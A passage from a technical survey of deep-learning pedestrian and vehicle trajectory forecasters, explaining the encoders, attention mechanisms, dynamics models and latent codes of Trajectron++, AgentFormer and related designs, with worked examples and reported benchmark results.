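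A model that applies attention only once, to finished summaries, cannot capture how an interaction developed. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2019) address this in *STGAT* by applying attention at every observed step and adding a second LSTM. Zhang and Zheng (2024) describe STGAT's stages in *An Accurate Spatial Temporal Graph Attention Network for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*. The first LSTM reads each pedestrian's positions and velocities. At each step, attention computes a weighted sum of the neighbours' current hidden states for every pedestrian, and the second LSTM reads the sequence of these sums. A decoder LSTM then receives the output of both LSTMs, plus noise.

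STGAT models time, then interaction, then time again, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of the two groups. It still has the limits of separate stages. Its attention compares only hidden states from the same time step, so an earlier movement can affect another pedestrian only if the first LSTM has retained information about it. The attention weights also add up to 1, so three neighbours with the same hidden state give the same result as one.

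### How Trajectron++ encodes a scene

Trajectron++ combines a recurrent network with the kind of CVAE described in the previous section and the directed graph described in the first section, whose edges depend on distance and agent class. The original Trajectron, by Ivanovic and Pavone, used undirected edges, so influence always ran both ways. Using distance to estimate which agents influence each other takes little computation. Learning which edges matter through attention over all agents requires keeping every pair in the graph, which Ivanovic and Pavone consider too slow for crowds.

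Take the car at the crossing. The network builds its summary of the car's situation from several parts:

- **History.** An LSTM with 32 hidden numbers reads the car's own past states, usually positions and velocities.
- **Neighbours.** At each step the model adds up the states of all neighbours of one class, such as pedestrians, element by element. An LSTM with 8 hidden numbers reads the resulting sequence. There is one such LSTM per edge type, so every pedestrian-to-car edge in the data trains the same weights.
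- **Edge types.** Attention combines the outputs for the different types into one influence vector.
- **Map.** A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over an image, reads the part of the map around the car, rotated to match the car's heading. It has four layers, followed by one that outputs 32 numbers.

Unlike an average, the sum in the second part preserves information about how many neighbours there are, but it loses the link between each neighbour's position and velocity. Suppose two pedestrians are ahead of the car, one 2 m to the left of its path and the other 2 m to the right. They may be walking towards each other or apart at equal speeds, or standing still. In all three cases the sideways positions and the velocities add up to zero at every step, so the LSTM receives the same sequence, although only the pair walking towards each other is about to block the road.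 Real pairs are rarely so symmetrical, but the sum loses the same information about them.

The attention in the third part uses the car's history vector h as the query. Ivanovic and Pavone give the score of edge type k, whose LSTM output is hₖ, as

sₖ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₖ + W₂h)

where v, W₁ and W₂ are learned. A softmax turns the scores into weights. The model can therefore give pedestrians more weight than other cars, but it can't single out one pedestrian among five, because the sum has already merged them. The original Trajectron also fades edges in and out as agents come into or leave range, which a later section describes.

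Concatenating the history, influence and map vectors gives a vector of 32 + 8 + 32 = 72 numbers. If the self-driving car's own plan is available, a bidirectional LSTM adds a summary of it, so a planner can compare how other road users might respond to different manoeuvres.

The prior network computes the probabilities of 25 codes from this joint vector. In training, the posterior network also receives a summary of the true future from another bidirectional LSTM. Because there are only 25 codes, Salzmann and colleagues calculate the reconstruction term by summing over all of them instead of sampling. They also add a term to the ELBO that rewards mutual information between the history and the code, to encourage the choice of code to depend on the agent's past behavior. The weight β on the KL term starts low and rises along an S-shaped curve.

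The decoder receives one agent's code and joint vector. Nothing links different agents' codes or future positions, so the forecasts are marginal.

### Predicting controls instead of positions

At each future step, the 128-unit GRU decoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over the agent's control, the quantity that changes its state. An equation of motion then converts the controls into positions.

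For a pedestrian, the control is simply velocity. If μ is the predicted mean velocity and Δt the length of a step, the mean position p changes by

pᵗ⁺¹ = pᵗ + μ Δt

A pedestrian at 2.0 m with a predicted mean velocity of 1.2 m/s and a step of 0.4 s has a next mean position of 2.0 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 2.48 m. This model is a single integrator, because adding up the control once over time gives the position. The variance of the position grows as well. In one dimension, with σᵤ the standard deviation of the velocity, Salzmann and colleagues have

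σ²ᵗ⁺¹ = σ²ᵗ + Δt² σᵤ²

Suppose the current position is known exactly and σᵤ is 0.3 m/s at every step. The first step adds a variance of (0.4 × 0.3)² = 0.0144 m², which gives a standard deviation of 0.12 m. After twelve steps the variance is 0.173 m² and the standard deviation is 0.42 m, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of time.

Adding variances like this assumes that velocity errors at different steps are independent once the code is fixed, which is optimistic. Someone who walks 0.3 m/s faster than predicted for the whole 4.8 seconds ends up 1.44 m ahead of the predicted position, which is more than three standard deviations. The network can compensate by predicting a larger σᵤ, but only if the training loss penalises errors in position.

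Cars need a different equation. Salzmann and colleagues use a unicycle model with four quantities: the position (x, y), the heading φ and the speed v. The controls are the acceleration a and the turning rate ω. Over time, the state changes as follows:

dx/dt = v cos φ, dy/dt = v sin φ, dφ/dt = ω, dv/dt = a

The velocity always points along the heading, since its sideways component, −(v cos φ) sin φ + (v sin φ) cos φ, is zero whatever the controls are. The modelled car therefore has to turn to move sideways, whereas a network that outputs positions directly could put a car's next position a metre to the side of its last one. At 7.5 m/s, with a turning rate of 0.2 radians per second, the modelled car travels 3.74 m forwards and 0.19 m sideways in half a second, and its heading changes by 5.7 degrees.

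The equation allows some impossible movements. The modelled car could spin on the spot while stopped, because its turning rate doesn't depend on its speed. A bicycle model, which links turning to speed and steering angle, would prevent that. Salzmann and colleagues rejected it because it requires the other vehicle's wheelbase, centre of mass and steering angle, which are hard to estimate from outside.

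The unicycle equations are also nonlinear, so a Gaussian over controls no longer gives an exact Gaussian over positions. The model linearizes the equations around the current state at each step, as an extended Kalman filter does. Trajectories built from sampled controls satisfy the constraint against sideways sliding exactly, while the calculated distribution satisfies it only approximately.

### What each part contributed

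Salzmann and colleagues started from a base model that had only the history and neighbour encoders and predicted velocities, then added the other parts one at a time. On ETH/UCY they used the density-based score described in the first section, with 2,000 samples, and reported it as a negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Integrating through the dynamics model improved the average from −0.74 to −1.14, with better scores on all five test sets. A difference of 0.40 nats means the density at the true position was typically about 1.5 times higher.

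Salzmann and colleagues attribute the gain to the training target. The integrated version trains on the likelihood of positions, while the base model trains on velocities and accumulates errors when it adds them up. The gain did not come from a more realistic equation, because a pedestrian's control is a velocity, which the base model already predicts. The closest of 20 samples got no closer to the truth, so the improvement was in the spread of the forecasts. Both versions benefited from a data leak, which the section on measured results corrects for, so the difference between their scores is more informative than either score alone.

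In a test on only one ETH scene, with a simple map of obstacles, the map encoder greatly reduced the number of impossible forecasts. Without the map, 4.6% of sampled trajectories ran into an obstacle, compared with 1.0% with it. Among pedestrians close enough to an obstacle for at least one sample to hit it, the share fell from 21.5% to 4.9%.

On nuScenes, dynamics integration again helped most, reducing both the negative log-likelihood and the final displacement error of vehicles at every horizon from one to four seconds. It also slightly increased the share of forecasts that left the road, because training on positions gave more varied predictions. Adding the map reduced that share without loss of accuracy. In one scene that Salzmann and colleagues show, the base model undershot a turn and predicted that a car would enter oncoming traffic. With integration, the forecast covered both a right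 turn and driving straight on, and with the map nearly all of the probability was on the correct side of the road.

### Four kinds of output

A discrete code and Gaussian outputs allow several ways of reading a forecast from the same trained network:

| Output | Choice of code | Choice of trajectory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | most probable code | most probable for that code | one trajectory |
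| z-mode | most probable code | sampled | variations on one behaviour |
| Full | sampled from the prior | sampled | samples across several behaviours |
| Distribution | all 25, weighted by the prior | none chosen | a probability formula for the future |

The first output suits comparisons with forecasters that give a single answer, and the third suits best-of-K scores. But the most likely trajectory can mislead. Suppose one code for "the car goes" has probability 0.4, and two codes for "the car yields", one for early braking and one for late braking, have probability 0.3 each. The most likely trajectory then shows the car going, although the model gives yielding a total probability of 0.6. A planner that uses the full distribution avoids this mistake.

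### Where these designs are still in use

Updating a recurrent encoder takes little compute, because each LSTM processes a new observation in one step without reprocessing the history. Salzmann and colleagues timed Trajectron++ on a laptop without using a graphics processor, and no forecast took longer than 1.2 seconds, even in crowded scenes.

Zhang and Zheng extended STGAT by adding a GRU before each of its three LSTMs, along with two small feed-forward networks, and report lower displacement errors on ETH/UCY than the original. In *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics*, Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) simulated a signalised junction using the main parts of Trajectron++: LSTM-encoded histories, summed neighbours, attention over edge types, 25 latent codes and a 128-unit GRU. They added the state of the traffic light as an input and trained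 the model on 36 hours of simulated traffic, modelled on a real junction in a North American city.

They then tested the model in a simulation, where it received two seconds of true motion for each of 1,026 vehicles and generated the rest of each path. Although the training traffic behaved ideally and the forecasting errors were low, 15.2% of the vehicles ran a red light and 47 stopped in the middle of the junction. An improved version also received each vehicle's position relative to fixed points on its route. This reduced the stops inside the junction to one, but 14.8% of vehicles still ran a red light. All 152 violations came from the westbound approach, where 44% of the vehicles drove through on red.

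## One sequence for all agents and times, and agent-aware attention

The recurrent and graph-based forecasters combine information over time in one component and across agents in another. AgentFormer does both in a single attention operation. Its input is one long sequence with a token for every agent at every observed step, ordered by time and, within each step, by agent:

x₁⁻ᴴ, x₂⁻ᴴ, …, x_N⁻ᴴ, x₁⁻ᴴ⁺¹, …, x_N⁰

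This makes N × (H + 1) tokens, or 12 for the three agents and four observed steps at the crossing. Suppose again that a pedestrian slowed down 1.5 seconds ago, at t = −3, and that the car began to brake at t = −2. AgentFormer compares the car's state at −2 with the pedestrian's state at −3, without first summarising either track.

### Putting time back

The states can be arranged in a table with one row per agent and one column per time step, so a state's position shows which agent it belongs to and when it occurred. Flattening the table into a sequence loses both pieces of information, because attention does not depend on the order of its tokens.

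The original transformer restores order by numbering the tokens along the sequence. In the flattened sequence that would give two agents different numbers at the same moment, and the gap between one agent's consecutive tokens would be N, which changes from scene to scene. AgentFormer therefore encodes the timestep and not the place in the sequence:

τₙᵗ(k) = sin( (t + H) / 10000^(k/d) ) for even k

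τₙᵗ(k) = cos( (t + H) / 10000^((k−1)/d) ) for odd k

τₙᵗ is a vector of d numbers indexed by k. The agent index n does not appear on the right-hand side, so all agents at one step receive the same vector. With d = 4 and H = 3, the vector is (0.91, −0.42, 0.02, 1.00) at t = −1 and (0.14, −0.99, 0.03, 1.00) at t = 0. The first pair of numbers changes quickly from step to step and the second pair slowly. The dot product of two such vectors depends only on how many steps separate them, which makes it easy for attention to learn weights that depend on the time between steps.

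A learned matrix W₁ transforms the agent's state, and a second one, W₂, merges the result with the time vector:

x̄ₙᵗ = W₂ ( W₁ xₙᵗ ⊕ τₙᵗ )

The symbol ⊕ means joining two vectors end to end. Because W₂ is linear, this amounts to adding a learned transformation of the time vector to the state, whereas the original transformer adds the time vector unchanged.

### Why the agents don't get numbers

Applying the same formula to the agent index n instead of the time t would restore the agent label. But a tracker lists agents in an arbitrary order, and swapping the car and a pedestrian in the list would change both of their codes and therefore the forecast. Twenty agents can be listed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, all describing the same scene. Agents 4 and 5 would also have more similar codes than agents 4 and 15, for no reason, and a scene with more agents than any training scene would contain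 codes that never appeared in training.

Yuan and colleagues want reordering the agents in the input to reorder the outputs in the same way and change nothing else. They call this property permutation invariance, while other papers call it permutation equivariance. Attention without agent codes already has it, and the difficulty is to keep it when adding agent identity.

### Two sets of weights and a mask

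AgentFormer's answer is to encode only whether two tokens belong to the same agent. Agent-aware attention has one pair of query and key matrices for tokens of the same agent and another pair for tokens of different agents:

AgentAwareAttention(Q, K, V) = softmax( A / √d ) V

A = M ⊙ (Q_self K_selfᵀ) + (1 − M) ⊙ (Q_other K_otherᵀ)

Q_self = Q W^Q_self, K_self = K W^K_self

Q_other = Q W^Q_other, K_other = K W^K_other

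In these formulas, d is the length of a key and ⊙ multiplies two matrices element by element. The mask M has a 1 where the row and column tokens come from the same agent and a 0 elsewhere. Because the sequence lists the agents in the same order at every step, tokens i and j belong to the same agent when i mod N = j mod N. This rule holds only if every agent has a token at every step. A later section gives the version for a changing set of agents.

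The weight matrices have the same size regardless of the number of agents. Reordering the agents moves the rows and columns of M along with the tokens, so each agent's forecast stays the same. The values V, however, have a single set of weights, so agent identity affects how much one token contributes to another but not the vector it contributes.

### Two people, two steps

Two people, A and B, stand on a line. At both of two steps, a second apart, one of them is at 0 m and the other at 1 m. Either both stood still or they swapped places. To keep the arithmetic short, let each token contain only a position and a time. The mask is:

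| | A, t = −1 | B, t = −1 | A, t = 0 | B, t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, t = −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, t = −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, t = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, t = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Take the third row, A's token at t = 0, and let A now be at 0 m.

In standard attention, a score depends only on the contents of the two tokens. Suppose the scaled scores are 2 for the token "0 m at t = −1", 0 for "1 m at t = −1", and 1 for each of the two current tokens. If both people stood still, the row of scores is (2, 0, 1, 1). The exponentials are 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 2.72, which sum to 13.83, so the weights are 0.53, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.20. If the two people swapped places, the token "0 m at t = −1" belongs to B, and the row becomes (0, 2, 1, 1).

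In agent-aware attention, suppose the "self" matrices give the scores (2, 2, 1, 1) and the "other" matrices give (0, 0, 1, 1), whichever positions the tokens contain. The mask row (1, 0, 1, 0) selects the "self" score where it has a 1 and the "other" score where it has a 0, so the combined scores are always (2, 0, 1, 1).

Let the value of each token simply be its position in metres. The outputs for A are then:

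| | Positions of the four tokens | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, stood still | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 0.53, 0.07, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Standard, swapped | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 0.07, 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Agent-aware, stood still | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 0.53, 0.07, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Agent-aware, swapped | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 0.53, 0.07, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.73 |

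Standard attention gives A the same output whether A stood still or has just walked over from 1 m, because both cases consist of the same four tokens. Different scores or more layers would not change this in standard attention, but agent-aware attention distinguishes the two cases.

The example overstates the problem, because AgentFormer's tokens also contain velocity, which differs between the two cases, and a network could in principle match up tracks from positions and velocities. Separate weights make this matching unnecessary. They also let the network use the two kinds of token differently, for instance using an agent's own past to detect changes of speed and a neighbour's latest position to detect a possible collision. The section on measured results reports how much accuracy this adds, using the figures Yuan and colleagues corrected after finding a bug in their code.

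### What the full comparison costs

Twenty agents observed for eight steps make 160 tokens and 160² = 25,600 pairs. The usual way to save computation is factorised attention, which alternates between comparing the steps of each agent separately (20 × 8² = 1,280 pairs) and comparing the agents at each step separately (8 × 20² = 3,200 pairs). Together these need 4,480 pairs, 5.7 times fewer than attention over the full sequence. Agent-aware attention, computed exactly as written above, produces two scores for each of the 25,600 pairs and discards one, so it computes 51,200 scores.

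For N agents and T steps, the ratio of flattened to factorised attention pairs is NT / (N + T), which stays below T however many agents there are. With eight steps, flattening produces less than eight times as many pairs. Long sequences are the bigger problem. A scene with 20 agents and 90 steps (nine seconds at ten steps a second) has 3.24 million pairs when flattened and 198,000 when factorised, a ratio of about 16.

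However, factorised attention passes information between events less directly. For the pedestrian's slowing at −3 to affect the car's token at −2, the time operation must first copy it into the pedestrian's token at −2, and the agent operation can then pass it to the car. One round of both operations connects every pair of tokens, but the intermediate token has a fixed size, and its contents are determined before any comparison with the car.

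### Three factorised designs

*Spatio-Temporal Graph Transformer Networks for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced STAR, a forecaster built entirely from attention, a year before AgentFormer. Its first block runs one transformer over each pedestrian's steps and, in parallel, another over the pedestrians at each step, then merges the results. The second block runs them one after the other, so information can pass across both agents and time. Only pedestrians within a set distance of each other exchange information, and the model updates these connections at every step, including predicted steps.

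STAR's temporal transformer never mixes tokens of different people, so it needs no identity code. Because of this separation, the model relates one person's past to another's present mostly in its second block. Yu and colleagues worried that attention would produce jumpy tracks because it does not itself enforce continuity. To smooth the tracks, they added a memory that stores each pedestrian's vectors and feeds them back in at the next prediction.

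*Scene Transformer*, by Ngiam, Caine and colleagues (2021), keeps a vector for every agent at every step, including future steps, and hides the future states from the input. Its layers alternate between attention across time and attention across agents. The paper rejects attention over all agent-time pairs at once for two reasons. It would require too much computation, and two agents of the same type would receive identical outputs at the same hidden future step because their input tokens are identical. Ngiam and colleagues call this second problem identity symmetry. Attending over one agent's steps at a time avoids it because each agent's visible past distinguishes its hidden steps from those of other agents.

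Ngiam and colleagues also tested replacing each pair of factorised layers with one layer that attends across all agents and times. The closest-sample ADE on the validation part of Argoverse, a driving dataset, rose from 0.609 m to 0.639 m, and the amount of computation increased. This is evidence against plain flattening, but much weaker evidence against AgentFormer, because the replacement layers had no way to mark which tokens belonged to the same agent. Agent-aware attention solves this identity problem, which Ngiam and colleagues describe.

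Girgis, Golemo and colleagues (2021) describe a third design, AutoBots, in *Latent Variable Sequential Set Transformers For Joint Multi-Agent Motion Prediction*. The encoder again alternates between attention over time and attention over agents. The decoder starts from learned vectors, one set for each possible future, and predicts all future steps of all agents in a single pass. It therefore cannot condition each predicted step on positions it has already generated. Each agent's future depends directly only on the encoding of that agent's own past, and other agents influence it through the encoder or through attention between agents at each future step.

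That last kind of attention greatly reduces collisions between predicted agents. On simulated pedestrian scenes from the TrajNet++ benchmark, the full model produced 139 collisions. A version that used attention across agents only in the encoder, and forecast one agent's future at a time, produced 1,144, and a version with no attention across agents produced 1,827.

AutoBots also takes little computation to train. The single-agent version trained on nuScenes in three hours on one desktop graphics card. On Argoverse, Girgis and colleagues estimate that AutoBots used about 0.4% of the computation that Scene Transformer did, but this assumes that Scene Transformer's hardware ran at peak speed for three full days. AutoBots had a higher closest-sample error on the Argoverse test set, 0.89 m compared with 0.80 m for Scene Transformer.

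Counting pairs is only a rough guide to speed. *Wayformer* (2022) compares designs by their measured latency on a GPU, using attention that covers several dimensions at once. Below 16 milliseconds, the best models encoded the agent's history, its neighbours and the map separately and combined them only at the end. Between 16 and 32 milliseconds, adding a shared encoder on top helped. Feeding everything into one encoder matched that quality only above 32 milliseconds. The choice of design mattered less as models got larger.

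### A distance limit

AgentFormer blocks attention between agents that are further apart than a threshold at t = 0. It sets every attention score between their tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them zero weight. Yuan and colleagues set the threshold to 100. If the unit is metres, this has no effect on ETH/UCY, where scenes are a few tens of metres across.

On roads, the distance threshold can remove all direct attention between agents that will meet within the forecast horizon. Two cars 150 m apart, each driving towards the other at 15 m/s, meet after five seconds, and the nuScenes horizon is six seconds. Information can still pass through a third agent that is close enough to both, since the model stacks several layers. The threshold is the same for every kind of agent and applies in both directions, unlike the perception ranges in Trajectron++. It does not reduce computation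 in a straightforward implementation, which calculates all the attention scores before overwriting those beyond the threshold.

### Where to put the origin

AgentFormer uses one coordinate frame for the whole scene, with its origin at the mean position of all agents at t = 0. This lets it forecast all agents in one pass, but it makes each agent's coordinates depend on which other agents are present. For example, if two agents on a line are at 0 m and 10 m, the origin is at 5 m and their coordinates are −5 and 5. If the tracker picks up a third agent at 80 m, the origin moves to 30 m and the first two agents' coordinates become −30 and −20, although neither has moved. The network has to learn from data to ignore this shift. It also has to learn to ignore the direction of the axes, so training rotates each scene by a random angle.

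An alternative is to centre the coordinate frame on each agent in turn. *MaTVT*, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), projects nearby tracks and map elements into a separate polar coordinate frame around each target agent, then uses a graph attention network to relate the agents to one another. Like AgentFormer, it accounts for road users' delayed reactions, but it does this by drawing features from each agent's last few steps, whereas AgentFormer compares all steps of all agents.

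Zhao, Ban and colleagues (2025) set out the trade-off in *DRoPE*. A scene-centred frame is cheap and less accurate. Agent-centred frames are more accurate but multiply the computation by the number of agents, because the model encodes the scene again for each one. A third approach, which they call query-centric, stores each element in its own frame and adds an encoding of the relative position to the key for every pair:

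K_ij = K_j + f(posᵢ − posⱼ)

A single pass then handles all agents, but N agents need N² such vectors in memory instead of N. Models of this type therefore usually let each agent attend only to its nearest neighbours.

Rotary encoding, which comes from language models, avoids storing data for each pair of tokens. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. A dot product does not change when both vectors rotate by the same angle, so position affects the attention score only through the difference between the two tokens' positions.

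This scheme fails for headings, because 360° is the same as 0°. Headings of 30° and 10° differ by 20°, and so do 10° and 350°. In a pair of numbers that rotates by half the heading, the first two become 15° and 5°, which differ by 10°, while the other two become 5° and 175°, which differ by 170°. Zhao and colleagues fix this by rotating every pair by the full heading. They use half of the attention heads for positions and half for headings. Pairwise encodings needed four to six times as many operations as this method and were slightly less accurate, with a closest-sample ADE of 1.39 m against 1.37 m on Waymo's traffic simulation task, but they were limited to the 50 nearest neighbours.

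Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when they rebuilt the method for *Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling*. On the same Waymo task, their version had an error of 1.92 m, compared with 1.67 m for a plain scene-centred transformer. The two teams used different base models, and the papers don't give enough detail to tell which difference explains the results. Xu and colleagues correctly point out that the method handles shifts of the scene but not rotations. If the scene turns by 90°, a car 10 m away along the x-axis ends up along the y-axis, and the rotary scores change.

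Their own model, DriveGATr, handles both exactly. It represents each position and heading as eight numbers from an algebra in which shifts and rotations are simple products, and it uses only layers whose outputs turn and shift with the scene. Part of the method is a way to get distances between agents from an ordinary dot product. The negative squared distance between points a and b is

−|a − b|² = −|a|² − |b|² + 2a·b

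which is the dot product of (1, |a|², a) and (−|b|², −1, 2b). For a = (1, 2) and b = (4, 6) these vectors are (1, 5, 1, 2) and (−52, −1, 8, 12), and their product is −52 − 5 + 8 + 24 = −25, as it should be for points 5 m apart. Each vector depends on one agent only, so the model needs no table of pairs.

When Xu and colleagues rotated a scene by 90° and shifted it by 100 m, DriveGATr's simulated trajectories rotated and shifted with it, while those of the scene-centred transformer changed considerably. That transformer had trained on randomly shifted and rotated scenes, much as AgentFormer trains on rotated ones, so this kind of augmentation does not guarantee that trajectories will move with the scene. DriveGATr's error of 1.42 m was also well below the scene-centred model's, though SMART, a larger model with pairwise encodings, did better at 1.35 m.

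DriveGATr and the rotary model alternate between attention across agents at each step and attention over each agent's own past, rather than flattening agents and time into one sequence. They use the saved computation to let every agent attend to the whole scene. In DriveGATr, extending each agent's attention from the four nearest map elements to the entire map reduced the error from 1.58 m to 1.42 m.

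## AgentFormer's latent codes, encoders and decoder

AgentFormer uses agent-aware attention in three networks: an encoder for the past, an encoder for the future, and a decoder. Each network has two layers with 8 attention heads and represents every token as a vector of 256 numbers. Each agent has a Gaussian latent code of 32 numbers, so the three agents at the crossing have 96 in total. Yuan and colleagues train a separate model for each of the five ETH/UCY test sets.

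### One training example

In an example recording with nuScenes timing, the car yields and both pedestrians cross. The model receives 12 observed states across the three agents, and during training it also receives their 36 true future positions.

The past encoder turns the 12 states into 12 feature vectors, each of which can contain information about other agents at other steps. Mean pooling averages each agent's four vectors into one. A small feed-forward network, the prior network, converts each average into 32 means and 32 standard deviations. Averaging loses detail about individual steps, but only the prior network uses the averages, and the decoder receives all 12 vectors.

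The future encoder takes the 36 true positions as tokens. Its self-attention relates them to each other, and its cross-attention adds information from the 12 past vectors. The model then pools each agent's outputs over the twelve future steps, and a second small network maps the result to the mean and standard deviation of that agent's posterior. The car's posterior therefore depends on what the pedestrians did as well as on its own braking. The model draws one code per agent from these posteriors, using the reparameterisation trick, and keeps it fixed over the whole horizon.

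The decoder starts with three tokens, one per agent, each made by joining the agent's current state to its code. Self-attention relates the three tokens to one another, and cross-attention connects them to the past vectors. The output is a position for each agent at t = 1. The model joins each predicted position to the same agent's code and adds the three new tokens to the sequence. The second pass therefore has six tokens and predicts t = 2, and the twelfth has 36 tokens and predicts t = 12.

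A causal mask stops each token from attending to tokens of later steps, so the vector for an early step doesn't change as the sequence grows. Tokens of the same step can attend to one another, so the car's first prediction can depend on the pedestrians' codes. It can't depend on their predicted positions at that step, because the decoder outputs all three agents' positions in the same pass. An agent can therefore react to a predicted movement only at the next step or later, and a step is half a second on nuScenes.

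### The loss, and an inconsistency in β

The loss is the negative ELBO plus the kind of variety loss that Social GAN uses, which penalises only the best of several sampled forecasts. For the ELBO's reconstruction term, Yuan and colleagues define the decoder's distribution as a Gaussian centred on the predicted trajectories Ŷ, with variance I/β, where I is the identity matrix here and not the map. Its negative log-density is

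(β/2) ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + constant

But the loss they print has the factor 1/(2β) in place of β/2. The two agree only at β = 1, the value they used, so the mismatch doesn't affect their results. It matters at other settings, because raising β gives the KL term more relative weight under the printed loss, as in the usual convention, but narrows the Gaussian and gives the reconstruction more weight under the stated variance.

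Both the prior and the posterior factorise over agents, so the KL term is a sum over the three agents and the 32 latent dimensions of each. Training caps its value, for reasons given in a later section.

Yuan and colleagues describe each code as an agent's intent. The word is loose because, as *Controllable Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Alignment* (2025) points out, no part of the loss assigns a meaning to any of the code's 32 numbers, so the first need not stand for speed or the second for turning.

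### One test example

At test time, AgentFormer draws the latent codes from the prior, as any CVAE does, and does not use the future encoder, the posterior or the loss. In the full system, the codes instead come from a separate trajectory sampler that Yuan and colleagues train in a second stage.

The decoder then works as it did in training. Each set of latent codes gives one forecast of the whole scene, so K futures require K sets. The decoder can process these sets in parallel because they share the same past vectors.

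AgentFormer uses the mean Ŷ as its forecast, without adding noise from the Gaussian around it. Forecasts from the same history therefore differ only through their latent codes. AgentFormer predicts one step at a time, but it makes no random choice at each step, unlike a language model that samples each word.

### Independent codes, joint futures

In formulas, the factorised prior is

p(Z | X, I) = p(z₁ | X, I) · p(z₂ | X, I) · … · p(z_N | X, I)

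where Z is the set of all codes and I is again the map. Each factor depends on every agent's history, but given that history, the model draws the codes independently.

Suppose each agent's code at the crossing had two equally likely values, "go" and "wait". If each agent simply followed its own code, six of the eight combinations would be impossible scenes, as with independent marginal forecasts. AgentFormer's decoder can avoid this because it has access to every agent's code. For example, it could use the car's code alone to determine all three agents' paths, so that the pedestrians wait if the code is "go" and cross if it is "wait". The forecasts would then contain only the two possible outcomes, each half of the time.

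Any correlation between the agents' futures that the history doesn't already explain must therefore come from the decoder. In principle, a sufficiently flexible decoder can turn independent random numbers into any joint distribution, but this is difficult to learn in training. The posterior codes for one recording all come from the same true future, so they are consistent with one another. If every code carries its own agent's decision, the decoder only reconstructs scenes from the two consistent combinations and isn't trained to turn the other six into consistent scenes.

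The KL term only weakly discourages this arrangement. It is 3 × 0.69 = 2.08 nats if three codes each encode the decision, and 0.69 nats if a single code encodes it for all the agents. At β = 1, the difference of 1.39 nats equals the reconstruction loss from an error of 1.7 units in one of the 36 positions.

The variety loss does run the decoder on codes drawn from the prior, including conflicting ones. But, like best-of-K scoring, it picks the best sample for each agent separately. Weng and colleagues show a scene where AgentFormer has a low error by this measure, though none of its samples is good for all the pedestrians at once. They retrained it as Joint AgentFormer, using losses that select one sample for the whole scene. In the same scene, the new model's best sample for the group was also the best for each pedestrian. So a decoder that can coordinate agents doesn't necessarily learn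 to do so.

### Evidence from an earlier model with the same kind of codes

ILVM, published a year before AgentFormer in *Implicit Latent Variable Model for Scene-Consistent Motion Forecasting* (Casas, Gulino and colleagues, 2020), also has one Gaussian code per agent, a prior and posterior that factorise over agents, and a decoder that combines all the codes. It detects vehicles in lidar data and forecasts their motion with one network. The prior, the posterior network and the decoder each perform one round of message passing on a graph that connects every vehicle to every other. The decoder is deterministic and outputs each whole trajectory at once.

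Casas and colleagues measured how often a forecast vehicle overlaps another in the same sampled scene within five seconds. On their own driving dataset the rate was 0.70%, against 2.67% for the best of nine earlier methods, which they had adapted to use the same sensor features. Changing one part of ILVM at a time gave these results:

| Version | Collisions | Best-of-15 scene ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70% | 0.76 m |
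| Prior and posterior for each vehicle use only that vehicle's data | 1.03% | 0.78 m |
| Decoder for each vehicle uses only that vehicle's code | 1.52% | 0.81 m |
| Decoder outputs a Gaussian for each position, and samples are drawn from it | 8.46% | 1.31 m |

The third row tests joint use of the codes most directly. When each vehicle's decoder lost access to the other codes, collisions more than doubled, while displacement error rose by only 5 cm. Displacement error alone would have shown little benefit from joint decoding. The section on measured results covers a similar test that Yuan and colleagues ran on AgentFormer.

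The last row shows that adding noise to each vehicle's positions separately after decoding leads to collisions. The noise is also independent from one step to the next, so some of those collisions probably come from jagged tracks rather than conflicting decisions. AgentFormer avoids both problems by outputting the mean.

Casas and colleagues also gave the forecasts to a motion planner. The planner's paths led to a collision within five seconds in 2.64% of cases, compared with 3.10% with the best earlier forecaster, and the car made about the same progress.

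### Correlated codes and discrete intentions

Another option is to make the codes themselves depend on one another. Bhattacharyya, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, in *Euro-PVI* (2021), do this in a model they call Joint-β-cVAE. Its prior is a chain:

p(Z | X) = p(z₁ | X) · p(z₂ | z₁, X) · … · p(z_N | z₁, …, z_N₋₁, X)

The posterior has the same structure, and attention computes how each code depends on the earlier ones. At the crossing, the model could draw "go" for the car first and then give "wait" a probability near 1 for each pedestrian, so conflicting combinations would become rare before decoding began. But the model has to draw the codes one after another, so sampling takes longer as the number of agents grows.

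Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the model on nuScenes and on their own recordings from Brussels and Leuven. They chose these cities because cars, pedestrians and cyclists often react to one another there. The table gives the final error for pedestrians and cyclists after three seconds, using the closest of 20 samples.

| Model | nuScenes | Euro-PVI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate codes, no interaction between agents | 0.17 m | 0.56 m |
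| Trajectron++ | 0.15 m | 0.54 m |
| Joint-β-cVAE | 0.13 m | 0.51 m |

In one Euro-PVI scene, Trajectron++ predicted that a pedestrian would step onto the road, while Joint-β-cVAE correctly predicted that the pedestrian would stay off it because of the approaching car.

These results don't show that correlated codes are better than AgentFormer's arrangement. The version with separate codes had no way to represent interactions, so the comparison doesn't test independent codes with a decoder that uses every agent's code. The error is calculated separately for each agent, so it doesn't measure whether the sampled scenes are consistent.

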